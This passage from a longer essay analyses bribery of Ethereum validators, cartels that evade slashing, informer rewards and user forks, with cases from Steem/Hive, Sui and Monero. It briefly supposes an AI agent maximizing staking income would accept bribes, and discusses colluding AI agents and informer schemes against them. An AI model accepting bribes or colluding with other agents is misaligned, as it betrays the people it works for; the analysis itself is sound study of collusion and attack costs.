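Validators can do some useful things for a briber without committing a punishable offence. One is to displace a new block by getting the chain to continue from an earlier one, so that the newer block no longer counts. This is possible only before the block becomes final. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* that a briber could displace a new Ethereum block for less than 0.09 ETH, or about $334. The total stake protecting Ethereum was then worth about $115 billion.

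Bribing validators is cheap because each one gives up very little. Every 12 seconds, about 35,000 validators vote on which block is the newest. A bribed validator votes for a different block than it otherwise would, but it doesn't sign two contradictory votes, so it can't be slashed. In a short fork, it earns 74 percent of the full reward even if its vote turns out to be wrong. If 15,000 validators share the 0.09 ETH bribe, each gets about two cents.

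Whoever chooses and orders the transactions in a block can often profit from them, for example by trading ahead of a large order. According to Soóki-Tóth and colleagues, the typical profit of this kind in a single block is well above what the briber would pay in bribes.

They also consider a briber who pays validators to leave Ethereum altogether. For example, Lido, the largest staking organization, had about 23.9 percent of the stake. If enough other validators left, its share would rise to a third, which could let it stop new blocks from becoming final. About 318,000 validators would have to leave, and bribing each with 9.23 ETH would cost about 2.9 million ETH, or $13 billion at the September 2025 price. The paper gives the number of active validators as 123,611, apparently a misprint for 1,123,611, since 318,000 is the required 28.3 percent of the larger number.

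A validator that leaves gives up years of income instead of part of the reward for a vote or two. Validators that stay earn more as others leave. By the formula that Soóki-Tóth and colleagues use, a validator earns about 1.2 ETH a year before the departures and almost 1.5 afterwards. The bribe has to match the higher figure, or the last validators needed would prefer to stay. At an interest rate of 8 percent, about nine years of that income is worth 9.23 ETH today.

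The briber's own staking income would rise by only about 76,000 ETH a year. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that the briber would need more than 250,000 ETH a year in profit from elsewhere to justify the expense. It might get this by drawing the departing money into its own financial service, or it might want to harm Ethereum regardless of profit. A validator could also take the bribe, leave and return under a new identity. The briber could prevent this by paying in instalments for as long as the money stayed out.

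### How many validators have to refuse

The cheap attack works only if enough validators accept. Let *α* be the briber's share of the stake, and *β* the share of the other validators that accept any profitable bribe. The rest always follow the protocol. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues find that the briber can displace a block if

2(1 − *α*)(1 − *β*) ≤ 0.4 + *α* + (1 − *α*)*β*.

The left side counts two rounds of votes for the honest block from the validators that refuse the bribe. The right side counts one round of votes for the rival branch from the briber and the validators it has bribed. The 0.4 is a temporary bonus that Ethereum gives to a block published on time.

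The condition is simpler if *r* stands for the refusers' share of the total stake, (1 − *α*)(1 − *β*). The briber and the bribed validators hold the remaining 1 − *r*, so the condition becomes 2*r* ≤ 1.4 − *r*, or *r* ≤ 46.7 percent. A briber with 10 percent of the stake needs 0.9(1 − *β*) ≤ 0.467, so it succeeds once about 48 percent of the other validators accept.

The attack also requires the briber to propose the two blocks immediately after the one it wants to displace. Ethereum chooses proposers at random, in proportion to their stakes, so one can calculate how often this happens from the briber's share of the total stake.

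| Briber's share of the stake | Share of other validators that must accept | Expected opportunities a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 65 |
| 20% | 42% | 230 |
| 30% | 33% | 454 |
| 40% | 22% | 691 |

A briber with 10 percent of the stake gets an opportunity about every 22 minutes on average, though it can't choose any block it likes. Displacing two honest blocks is harder because the refusers' share must be below 35 percent, so the same briber would need about 61 percent of the other validators.

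These figures assume that messages arrive within four seconds, that stakes stay the same during the attack, and that every validator willing to take a bribe notices the offer in time. Nobody knows what *β* is. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues treat it as given and leave a full game-theoretic analysis of the voting bribe to later work. The 48 percent is therefore a threshold and doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

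Within the model, though, safety depends entirely on validators that refuse bribes on principle, because self-interested validators accept them by definition and face no penalty. Refusing a bribe is close to altruistic punishment, since a validator that keeps voting for the honest block gives up income to enforce a rule that benefits everyone.

Refusing costs a validator only about two cents. People punish less when punishing costs them more, and refusing bribes may work the same way, so many validators might refuse at this price. But a briber who expected to make 10 ETH from displacing a block could offer each of 15,000 validators more than $2 and still profit.

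Validators may refuse bribes for other reasons. Many probably run the standard software and never look for bribes. Large staking companies have reputations to protect. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues note that the public record of who took a bribe may discourage validators, although cryptography could hide it. The researchers also expect profit-seeking software to watch for offers and automatically accept any that beat the reward for acting honestly. An AI agent told only to maximize its staking income would do the same.

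Deb and colleagues report that most Ethereum validators run MEV-Boost, an addition to the standard software that lets them earn more by taking part in an auction for the profits available in a block. Using it is not an attack on the chain, but its wide use suggests that many validators will depart from the standard software when it pays.

### Getting by with fewer honest validators

Other designs need fewer principled participants, or need them somewhere else. *STAKE* (2026) describes a protocol meant to stop a colluding majority from spending the same money twice. It still requires slightly more than a third of participants to be honest, or at least 34 out of every 100.

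*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* assumes no honest validators. Safety depends on one honest full node, a computer that stores the chain's records and supplies them to users but doesn't vote. Users send the node every certificate they receive and wait briefly before accepting a payment. If a conflicting certificate appears, they accept neither. The attacker doesn't know which node is honest, so it doesn't know which one to bribe or shut down.

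This reduces the number of principled participants needed to one, but full nodes have no stake and earn no rewards, so that participant is a volunteer. Users who see a conflict also permanently stop accepting new transactions, and the paper rules out this halt only if the briber's budget is less than roughly one validator's stake.

Bribes can still keep some transactions off the chain in this design. An attacker can bribe other validators with the rewards its own validators earn. If the attacker supplies 33 of the 67 signatures on each block, these rewards let it exclude transactions that carry up to about 49 percent of the available fees, block after block. To exclude more, it must spend its own money, in an amount equal to the additional fees, so a user can get a transaction through by offering a high enough fee.

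### Raising the price of silence

A briber may only need witnesses to an offence to keep quiet. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (Mouallem, Eyal and colleagues, 2026) studies watchers who are supposed to alert a smart contract when something goes wrong. A single valid alert is enough, so the briber has to silence every watcher. How much this costs depends heavily on what happens to the fines for staying silent.

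Suppose there are ten watchers. The contract splits a fixed reward of 1 among those who raise the alarm and, if anyone does, fines each of the others 1. If the contract destroys the fines instead of adding them to the reward, a watcher earns at most 1 by raising the alarm and loses at most 1 by staying silent. A bribe of just over 2 is therefore enough to keep each watcher silent, or about 20 in total.

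The contract could instead drop the fixed reward and give the fines to those who raise the alarm. A watcher who speaks up when the other nine are silent would then collect 9, so the briber has to offer each of the ten watchers about 9, or 90 in total. Bribing 100 watchers costs about 200 if the contract destroys the fines and 9,900 if it pays them out. Mouallem and colleagues prove that with fixed fines and a fixed budget, no design can make the cost of bribery grow faster than the square of the number of watchers.

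Their result requires watchers to decide without seeing what the others do. They also analyse a version in which the watchers take turns and each can collect the fines of those who stayed silent earlier. A briber can defeat this version for half as much, or 45 in the example with ten watchers, but this version needs only one transaction when there is an alarm.

The high price depends on the watchers' distrust of one another. Nobody pays a fine if all ten raise the alarm or all ten stay silent, but they earn nothing in the first case and keep their bribes in the second. Ten watchers who could make a binding agreement would therefore accept almost any bribe, and so would one company secretly running all ten. Mouallem and colleagues also assume that the blockchain records alerts on time, so their design can't help if the validators leave the alerts out.

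### Defences against the Ethereum attacks

Of the several defences Soóki-Tóth and colleagues propose, faster finality looks the most promising against the cheap attack. If each block became final almost immediately, an attacker could displace it only by reversing a final block and risking slashing. But bribed validators could still leave a transaction out of a block.

Higher rewards would make bribes more expensive, but very inefficiently. By the paper's formula, Ethereum pays validators about 1 million ETH a year in new coins. Increasing the reward tenfold would add 9 million ETH a year and raise the price of displacing a block to only about 0.9 ETH.

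Making validators wait longer to withdraw their stakes would discourage them from accepting bribes to leave. At an interest rate of 8 percent, waiting a year for 32 ETH costs about 2.4 ETH, which would raise the required bribe from 9.23 to about 11.6 ETH. But honest validators would face the same delay when they wanted to leave, and the delay wouldn't deter bribes for votes. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues also suggest rewarding people who expose bribery.

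### How much the lack of known cases proves

The obvious objection is that well-documented cases of validators taking bribes to displace blocks are hard to find. If a block costs only $334 to displace and can be worth much more, someone should have tried it. Buterin raised a similar puzzle about Bitcoin in 2015 and suggested that enough miners might be altruistic to make attackers doubt they would succeed.

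But Karakostas and colleagues warn that bribery is difficult to identify, especially when the payment happens off-chain. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues explain that an Ethereum upgrade in May 2025 made it practical for a smart contract to check thousands of votes at once and pay for them automatically. The lack of known cases in the several years before then is therefore weak evidence about whether such bribes would work now.

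The closest real case is Qubic's campaign against Monero, a currency that relies on miners. In August 2025, Qubic, another blockchain network, directed a large amount of computing power at Monero and announced a "51% takeover." *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) reports that Qubic sold the Monero it mined and used the money to support the price of its own token and pay its miners bonuses. During parts of the campaign, Qubic also withheld blocks and released them later so that other miners wasted their work.

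Qubic never came close to lasting control. Lee and Kim estimate that it produced 23.38 percent of Monero's blocks on average. Its share approached or briefly exceeded half in a few separate hours but never reached 51 percent over a whole day. More blocks than usual dropped out of the chain and forks became longer, yet Qubic earned no more Monero than it would have by mining honestly. Monero's users monitored the campaign and, when they could, published blocks that Qubic was holding back.

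Qubic's campaign provides little evidence of how many Ethereum validators would refuse a bribe, because Qubic's miners had no stakes to lose and joining a mining pool for a bonus is different from accepting a bribe to break a rule. It does show that an organization can pay for an attack that earns nothing extra on the chain it targets, which makes the outside profit in the Ethereum calculations more plausible. Lee and Kim could study the campaign partly because Qubic advertised it and later disclosed keys that identified its blocks. A briber who paid a few large validators in private would leave much less evidence.

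## Majorities that can block their own punishment

Slashing makes bribery expensive only if other validators help carry it out. On Ethereum, according to *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021), the validator proposing a block includes the proof of an offence, the others check it, and the proposer earns a reward. This works well against a single offender, but when most validators are offenders, their own votes decide whether the block containing the proof counts.

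Ethereum's penalties rise with the number of validators slashed around the same time, so they are designed to be harshest on large groups. But a larger group can also do more to keep the penalty off the chain.

| Offenders' share of the stake | Penalty for each under the rules | What the offenders can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A single validator | 1 ETH or less | Nothing |
| 10% | About 10.6 ETH | Leave the evidence out of their own blocks, which only delays it |
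| Just over a third | All 32 ETH | Stop every block from becoming final, including one with the evidence |
| Two thirds | All 32 ETH | Finalize blocks of their choice without the evidence |

### Slashings so far

Ethereum's actual slashings all belong near the top of this table. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counts 248 up to 15 May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for proposing two blocks at once. In 81 percent of cases, the penalty followed within ten slots, or two minutes. Nobody wanted to detect and report offences in the dataset example, but someone evidently does so quickly when the proof is simple, the reporter earns a reward and nearly all the other validators are innocent.

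By February 2024, Ethereum had slashed 414 of the roughly 1,174,000 validators that had ever made a deposit. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* says that, as far as the company knows, operators' mistakes caused all of these cases. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* describes a larger incident on 10 September 2025, in which most of the validators had links to one operator, Ankr. One validator lost 0.3 ETH, less than 1 percent of a standard stake. AMBCrypto reports that investigators also blamed the operators for this incident, and that Ethereum had slashed fewer than 500 validators since 2020.

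These cases don't show whether slashing deters cartels. People who make mistakes haven't weighed the penalty against a profit, and the 40 validators in the 2025 incident were less than 0.004 percent of all validators. The record also wouldn't show a cartel that slashing had deterred, or one that kept the evidence against itself off the chain.

A short list of slashings on other chains is also poor evidence of how many validators would attack if attacking were profitable, because some chains have no automatic penalties. Solana, another large blockchain, has never slashed a validator, according to Helius, a company that provides services for it. But Solana has had no automatic penalty and has relied on people to agree on one after an attack. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025), in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, surveyed the largest staked networks and found others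 without automated penalties.

### Attackers with less than two thirds

Attackers who hold between a third and two thirds of the stake can do serious damage, but they can't run the chain alone. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, work out when a protocol can punish them for it. In the attack they study, the attacker gets honest participants to accept two conflicting histories in order to spend the same money twice.

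They focus on what happens after an attack because the attack itself can be cheap. The attacker needs a lot of stake, but only while the attack lasts. At 8 percent annual interest, holding a third of Ethereum's $115 billion stake for one day costs about $8 million. If the attacker isn't punished and the price holds, the attacker keeps the coins and their value.

A collapse in the currency's price would hurt the attackers, but it would also hurt honest holders, and Budish and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that such attacks crash prices. They look instead for protocols that take money only from the attackers. Whether a protocol can guarantee this depends on the network, the attackers' share and whether honest validators stay online.

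| Do messages arrive within a known time? | Are honest validators always online? | Attackers' share | Can a protocol guarantee targeted punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not always | Half or more | No |
| Not always | Yes | A third or more | No |
| Yes | Yes | Less than two thirds | Yes, with slashing |

A good protocol can prevent the attack if the attackers' share is below a half in the first case or below a third in the second. The two-thirds limit in the last case is also exact, at least for protocols that keep running whenever attackers hold less than a third.

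The result for the first case rests on a symmetry between two equal groups of validators that don't hear from each other. Because validators may be offline, each group has to keep confirming transactions without the other. If one group was silent on purpose and later publishes its own version of the history, someone who arrives at that point can't tell which group was malicious. Any rule that fines the malicious group in this case would therefore fine the honest one if the roles were reversed.

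In the second case, there are three equal groups, one of them malicious, and messages between the two honest groups face long delays. The malicious group votes with both and pretends to each that it has heard nothing from the other. The honest groups confirm conflicting transactions. By the time they find out, the attackers may have sold their stake, in which case even a collapse in the price would not hurt them.

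For the last case, Budish and colleagues design a protocol that does punish the attackers. It produces proof of who signed conflicting votes and gets that proof to honest validators before the attackers can cash out. The honest validators then agree on a new starting state without the attackers' stake. The existing protocol they built on has two rounds of voting and doesn't guarantee that the proof arrives in time, so Budish and colleagues added a third round.

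Their protocol uses two time limits. Ordinary messages have to arrive within seconds or less. In an emergency, honest validators may need days or weeks to reach one another, perhaps outside the network, and stakes must stay locked long enough for them to do so. Budish and colleagues use this to justify Ethereum's slow withdrawals. Punishing an attacker of this size may therefore depend on people contacting each other and restarting the chain, which is much less automatic than a fine for one double vote.

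Deb and colleagues similarly rely on people when they put the cost of corrupting a chain at a third of its stake. In their calculation, bribed validators lose their deposits on the surviving chain, the one users have agreed to keep. If a rival version appears well after the first, users can see which came first and reject the later one. If the two appear almost together, Deb and colleagues say that even honest users can't agree on which to keep. If the rival appears only after weeks or months, the attackers may have already withdrawn their deposits, leaving nothing to slash.

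They therefore advise exchanges not to pay out cash until the ambiguous period has passed. This is sensible for exchanges, but it doesn't help users choose between two versions that appear together. A briber faces the full cost of a third of the stake only if users settle on an honest chain while the offenders' money is still on it.

### The monopoly threshold

Attackers with two thirds of the stake need neither a faulty network nor anyone else's votes. In *Too Late to Slash*, Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) define the monopoly threshold as the smallest share of voting power with which any coalition can both finalize two conflicting blocks and choose which transactions go into the blocks it finalizes. A coalition of this size can therefore keep evidence of its offence out of those blocks.

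The exact share of stake that validators need to block their own punishment depends on the protocol. It should be about two thirds where votes from two thirds of the stake finalize a block, which is much more than the one third that can break a chain when the network fails.

The usual argument for slashing is that such a coalition would never form. Suppose there are 100 equal validators, each with a stake of 32, and a coalition needs 67 of them to succeed. Some always follow the protocol and the rest do whatever pays best, but nobody knows who is who. A successful attack would bring each member of the coalition 0.01. If a validator could find partners only by signing two conflicting blocks and hoping that others followed, it would risk 32 to gain 0.01, so it would have to be about 99.97 percent sure of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

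Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that conditional commitments remove this risk. Each willing validator first announces that it will join if enough others do. An announcement isn't a double vote, so it can't get anyone slashed under the standard rule. If the willing validators fall short of the threshold, none of them attacks. If they reach it, they sign the conflicting blocks and can then keep the evidence off the chain until they have withdrawn their stakes.

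In the model, a validator gains *ε* if the attack succeeds with it as a member, and loses its stake *s* if it is slashed or can't withdraw in time. When all willing validators follow the plan, the payoffs are simple:

- If the willing validators are below the threshold, each gets 0.
- If they are at or above it, each gets *ε*.

With 60 willing validators, each gets 0, and none can do better by changing its behaviour, because one validator can't raise the total to 67. With 70, each gets 0.01, the most anyone can get in the model, while a validator that stays honest as the others attack gets 0. The same reasoning applies to every mix of honest and willing validators, so no validator has to guess how many are willing.

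The stake *s* drops out because a validator that follows the plan never loses it. Neither raising the stake from 32 to 3,200 nor cutting the gain to a millionth changes the result. This is the cartel case of the payoff inequality, where *p* is zero. In the bribery models, valid evidence leads to slashing by assumption, so a larger deposit always helps.

A protocol could try to punish validators for the announcements themselves. To prevent this, Chung and Liu-Zhang describe a version in which validators announce anonymously and leave a deposit, so that nobody gains by enrolling twice. Because the protocol can't tell who made the announcements, it can't punish anyone for them without risking punishing honest validators. The willing validators wait for enough signals before acting, as the coordinated punishers of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles did, but the validators do so to escape punishment.

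According to eth2book.info's *Technical Overview*, Ethereum's slashing rules put a well-defined price on reversing finalized blocks. A coalition above the monopoly threshold can avoid paying it, and Chung and Liu-Zhang conclude that the amount staked does not measure how much value a chain can protect. They call their construction idealized and acknowledge that slashing is still useful against careless operators, such as those who run the same signing key on more than one machine.

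### What the theorem assumes

Universal honesty is also an equilibrium in this model. If the other 99 validators are honest and announce nothing, one willing validator can't reach 67, so by the payoff formula it gets at most 0, which it also gets by staying honest. The theorem proves that a cartel can be stable once its members expect one another to join, but it doesn't explain why they would come to expect this.

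Validators that start out honest may well stay honest. Announcements are free in the model, so a validator that expects no partners is indifferent between announcing and keeping quiet. If announcing cost even a little, or made customers suspicious, keeping quiet would be strictly better.

Joining is also free of risk only if the other members do as they said. Suppose 70 validators announce that they are willing to join, but five of them are infiltrators who never intend to sign. The other 65 sign conflicting blocks and end up two short of the threshold. They have now produced proof of their own guilt and can't be sure of keeping it off the chain. The model rules this out by assuming that honest validators never announce, though a real defender of the chain might.

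Another assumption is that the attack doesn't lower the currency's price. With a stake of 32 and a gain of 0.01, a fall of little more than 0.03 percent before the members sold would leave them all worse off than if nobody had attacked. But this wouldn't necessarily break up the cartel. With 70 willing validators, the attack goes ahead even if one drops out, and that validator does better to stay in because it would otherwise suffer the same price fall without gaining the 0.01. A price fall gives each member a reason to refuse only when there are exactly 67 of them, because then any one can stop the attack.

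The members also need time to withdraw. In the model, voting power stays fixed until they all leave together, but Ethereum makes departing validators queue. *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the wallet company began withdrawing 17,000 validators with more than 523,000 ETH at the start of October 2026, after a security incident. The queue then grew to more than $2 billion, according to *Ethereum’s $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity* (Thompson, 2026). Two thirds of the roughly 1.12 million validators Ethereum had in September 2025 would be about 44 times MetaMask's 17,000.

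The cartel would also lose its majority if its members left one at a time. If 70 of the 100 validators attack and the honest ones stay, the cartel falls below two thirds of the remaining stake once eleven members have left. The other 59 would still have stakes to lose. A cartel could protect more of its members by starting with a larger majority, but it would need more willing validators.

A long queue also gives users time to respond, for instance by moving to a fork where the attackers have no stake. The model omits this response, although Chung and Liu-Zhang say it may be the only effective remedy after such an attack.

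### Informers inside a cartel

A cartel has a second-order problem of its own, because each member would like the others to take the risks. In the basic model, every validator that announced shares in the gain, even if it never signs the conflicting blocks. If the others can succeed without its signature, a member does just as well by not signing, and it would do better if signing were even slightly risky. A member might also report the others for a reward.

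Competition authorities already exploit this weakness. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes leniency programmes, which typically spare the first company to confess and reduce the fines of others that cooperate. When MAN revealed a cartel among European truck makers, it avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Daimler, Iveco and Volvo/Renault got reductions that depended on when and how much they helped.

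Ethereum's reward for recording evidence could tempt a cartel member in the same way. Chung and Liu-Zhang show that a cartel could counter this by having each member leave a deposit in a smart contract, which destroys all the deposits if any member is slashed. Informing doesn't pay if the deposit is at least as large as all the rewards a member could collect by reporting the others. Members also get their deposits back only if they signed the conflicting blocks, which discourages them from leaving the signing to others.

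This contract closely resembles the one that made the five AI agents deliver their data. A program can enforce an agreement to attack the chain just as effectively, so programmable commitment can solve the second-order problem for cartels as well as for people who want to cooperate.

The deposits can be very large, however. With 100 validators and a reward of 1 for each offender reported, the theorem's condition requires a deposit of 99 from each member. With 1.12 million validators, even a reward of 0.01 requires more than 11,000 from each, although a standard stake is only 32. Smaller deposits might be enough, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. For an operator with a tenth of the total stake, a deposit of 11,000 would be only about 0.3 percent of what it has staked. A cartel of a few big staking companies would therefore be far easier to sustain than one of many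 small validators.

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) analyses this contest between rewards and deposits for many kinds of collusion. Suppose five players can each gain 1 by colluding, and each has given the system's designer a deposit of slightly more than 1. If anyone informs, all five lose their deposits. A lone informer receives slightly more than it lost, but if two or more inform, nobody gets a reward.

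This is enough to prevent collusion if the players have no contract of their own. Any one of them would gain by informing, so they can't all stay silent. Once somebody informs, at least one of the others loses more than it made by colluding, so it would have done better to stay out.

The colluders can counter a reward for informing with a contract that takes all their deposits as soon as anyone informs. Kelkar and colleagues prove that a large enough deposit defeats any such reward. Letting people inform anonymously doesn't help, since the contract can take everyone's deposit without identifying the informer. Evidence that identifies every colluder doesn't help either. The designer has to announce the reward first, so the colluders can make their deposits large enough to defeat it.

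Designers can force the colluders to post very large deposits. Suppose the designer takes slightly more than 3 from each of the five players and gives the whole sum to a lone informer. The informer then nets 12, so the colluders could keep everyone quiet by threatening to take 12 from anyone who informs. A cheaper plan is to let one member inform and make it share the reward. Each of the other four gained 1 and lost 3, so each needs 2 to break even. The colluders then need a deposit of about 8 from anyone able to inform.

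This figure grows with the number of colluders. With 1,000 colluders, each extra $1,000 in the designer's deposit adds almost $1 million to the deposit they need. That would probably stop many groups from colluding, although in principle a rich enough group could always pay.

Kelkar and colleagues find that the designer can do even better in one setting, where a group of servers provides a permanent service and can leave its deposits with the designer indefinitely. A customer who secretly buys one improper service would then also have to leave a deposit with the colluders indefinitely, because it could otherwise inform on them later. This would probably cost a one-time customer more than the service is worth. Validators in a cartel, by contrast, can make informing unprofitable by all withdrawing their stakes.

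Some groups don't need deposits. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) distinguishes colluders who rely on contracts from coalitions whose members trust one another and never harm each other. Rewards for informers are much less effective against these trusting coalitions.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes informer rewards for groups of AI agents with physical bodies, such as robots. An agent uses an anonymous address to report a plan to collude and leaves a deposit with its report. The system's manager puts up a reward, and a smart contract pays the agent once the collusion is confirmed. The cartel deposits that Kelkar and colleagues describe could still keep such agents quiet, but the manager is not one of the colluders.

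A validator that informs on two thirds of its fellow validators can't count on an outsider like this, because both the evidence and the reward have to go into blocks that the accused finalize. A contract on another blockchain could pay the informer without the cartel's permission, and someone might inform for the money. But the contract couldn't take the cartel's stake, which is on the chain that the cartel controls.

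## Users punishing validators by leaving or forking

A cartel that keeps evidence off its chain still needs people to use that chain. If exchanges, shops and ordinary holders stop accepting its coins, the stake it saved from slashing is worth very little. Users can also start a fork, a version of the chain that continues separately, and leave the cartel's stake out of it. Chung and Liu-Zhang call this social slashing. They write that "the enforcer is the defendant" when a protocol does the slashing, but a fork brings in enforcers whom the attackers don't control.

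A fork needs social consensus, an agreement outside the protocol among users, developers and businesses on which chain and rules to accept. Reaching it takes work, and users have the same reasons as everyone else to leave that work to others.

### What users have to do

Some offences are easy for users to punish. Eigen Labs, the company behind the staking service EigenLayer, describes what would happen if most of Ethereum's validators signed an invalid block, such as one that created coins from nothing. Full nodes would reject the block automatically, because their software checks every block no matter how validators voted. Users would stay on the valid chain, and coins on the invalid chain would lose nearly all their value. The protocol on the valid chain would slowly drain the colluding validators' stakes because they were not voting there.

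But a cartel can do a lot of harm without signing an invalid block. If it leaves evidence out of its blocks, they are still valid and everyone's software keeps following the chain. If it finalizes two conflicting blocks, each may be valid on its own. In either case, people have to do four things themselves.

| Task | Who pays | What happens to a user who leaves it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the offence | Whoever runs a node and watches | Nothing, if someone else is watching |
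| Agreeing on blame and preparing the fork | Whoever investigates, argues and writes the software | Nothing, if someone else does it well |
| Running the new software | Each user | The user is stuck on a chain that others are leaving |
| Bearing losses during the split | Everyone, but especially businesses and people with payments pending | Nobody can leave this to others |

Noticing the offence and preparing the fork are public goods. Censorship is especially hard to notice because, as Eigen Labs points out, an observer has to be online while it happens. Someone who arrives later can see that a transaction is missing but can't tell whether anybody sent it in time. Eigen Labs suggests that many small computers could each watch a random sample of transactions, which would let more people take part because each would need fewer resources.

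Running the new software is different, because users do it mostly for their own sake. Suppose a chain has 10,000 users. Each gets up to 10 from the chain they use, in proportion to the share of other users on it, plus 2 if no cartel controls it. Switching to the fork costs 1. If a share *x* of the others switch, a user who switches gets 10*x* + 1 and a user who stays gets 10(1 − *x*), so switching is better when *x* is above 45 percent. If everyone switches, each gets 11, compared with 10 if everyone stays.

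Even Cal would switch, because he would get 0 on a chain that everybody else had left. A punishment fund needed a fine for Cal not paying his share, but a successful fork needs no fines because users who miss it lose out anyway.

The people who start the fork have a harder choice. When only 20 percent have switched, a user who switches gets 3 and a user who stays gets 8. Suppose investigating the offence and writing the software also costs 500. No ordinary user would spend 500 to gain 1, though a business with 6 percent of the chain's activity could expect to gain 600.

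### Guards in a circle

If validators need users to watch them, who watches the users? Leonid Hurwicz (2007) took up this regress in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* If every guard needs another guard, enforcement seems to require infinitely many guards, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available."

Hurwicz thought the regress could end. A few guardians, whom he called intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power to discipline those below them. Even without intervenors, self-interest may be enough to end the regress. He mentions an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, until higher officials set up a sting operation that helped their careers.

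The chain of guards can also form a loop. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Hurwicz says that this works if watching makes people honest, which is a large assumption. Suppose each guard does his job only when the guard watching him does his. Then all three could stay honest, or all three could go on stealing. A single intervenor rules out the second outcome. If guard 2 is honest regardless of what the others do, guard 1 has to be honest too, and he then keeps guard 3 honest.

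Validators and users form a similar circle. Validators stop users from spending the same coin twice, and users can abandon validators that cheat. The circle removes the need for another level of guards, but without someone like guard 2, it may settle on either outcome.

Hurwicz's main example is an election, in which voters remove supervisors who tolerate corruption. He says voters have both the incentive and the power to do this. He seems to overstate the incentive, because a single vote almost never decides an election, so each voter has little reason to find out who is corrupt. A fork gives users a better reason to take part, since they have to choose a chain and want to be on the one that others use. However, an election has a fixed date and binds the losers, while the losers of a fork can keep running the old chain.

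### Altruism, coordination and exit

On one view, the regress always ends with somebody who acts at a loss. This looks right when an offence harms only a few people. Suppose a cartel leaves out the report against the AI agent that never delivered its data. Four agents are wronged, and the chain's other users lose nothing. The fork no longer offers those users an extra 2, so each would be 1 worse off even if everyone switched. Together they would spend about 10,000 on switching to enforce a deposit of 1.2. They might do it if they feared being next, but otherwise they would have to be very public-spirited.

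A more hopeful view is that users only need to coordinate. This fits an attack that threatens everybody, such as large-scale double-spending, because each user then has a selfish reason to switch once they expect enough others to. Announcing a date for the fork lets users switch together so that nobody loses by moving early, much as signalling let rare punishers avoid acting alone. But the cartel benefits if users expect each other to stay, because then they all stay, even though they would all be better off on the fork.

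Users can leave altogether without anyone's agreement. In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, the option to leave allowed cooperation to start again. A holder who sells because the validators look dishonest is protecting himself, and the falling price penalizes the cartel as a side effect.

Coin holders can't all leave by selling, since every seller needs a buyer. The first to sell escape most of the loss, which falls on whoever holds the coins afterwards. A fall in price also hurts honest validators, as Budish and colleagues pointed out. A fork can handle both problems better, because it lets users leave together and keep their balances, and it can delete the attackers' stake without touching anyone else's.

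Coordination probably explains why most people follow a fork, and the threat of exit limits how badly a cartel can treat users. Neither explains well who does the early work. That person needs either a large interest in the outcome or a willingness to spend time and money to benefit others.

### Steem and Hive

The best-known attempt to escape captured validators took place in 2020 on Steem, a social media blockchain. Steem's validators are called "witnesses". According to *SoK* (2024), 20 witnesses control Steem, and people elect them by voting with their coins.

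On 14 February 2020, Steemit announced a partnership with Tron, another blockchain, and Steemit's chairman said he had sold the company to Tron's founder, Justin Sun. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that the community responded on 24 February with new software that took away the voting power of many coins belonging to Tron and Steemit. *SoK* puts Sun's share at 30 percent of all coins, though other accounts put it closer to 20 percent.

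On 2 March, Sun's side overturned the restriction with help from three exchanges, Huobi, Binance and Poloniex, which held coins for their customers. They committed more than 42 million Steem Power, the locked, vote-carrying form of the currency. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sun took over the whole committee of witnesses within an hour.

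Buterin called the episode a "de facto bribe attack". Many of the voters were exchange customers who had given the exchanges their votes in return for convenience.

The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that by 3 March the exchanges Huobi and Binance had denied taking bribes and withdrawn their votes. Several Steemit employees resigned, including the lead blockchain developer. Sun said he had never meant to take over the network. In a statement quoted by ForkLog, he said he wanted to protect "the sanctity of private property" from "malicious hackers", by which he meant the witnesses.

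The community decided to leave anyway. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020) dates the fork to 20 March, 18 days after the takeover. The new chain, Hive, began as a copy of Steem with a few small upgrades, and its purpose was to remove Sun's company.

Copying the chain made the fork easy to follow. An ordinary holder could have coins on both chains and wait to see which one other people preferred. The burden was heavier for the organizers, who had to prepare the software and persuade others to move, and for the employees who gave up their salaries. Some of them may have expected to profit from Hive, so their behaviour isn't clear proof of altruism.

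The fork also hurt Sun less than slashing would have. He lost influence over the people who left, but he kept the old Steem chain and his coins there, while his opponents had to rebuild elsewhere. He lost money only to the extent that his coins fell in value.

### The frozen money on Sui

In 2025, validators on the Sui blockchain used a similar power for a purpose most people approved of. On 22 May, a thief exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, an exchange built on Sui, and took about $223 million. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* reports that validators, coordinating with the Sui Foundation, changed a configuration file so that their computers rejected the thief's transactions. This froze about $160 million without a vote or a change to the protocol, but roughly $60 million had already left the blockchain.

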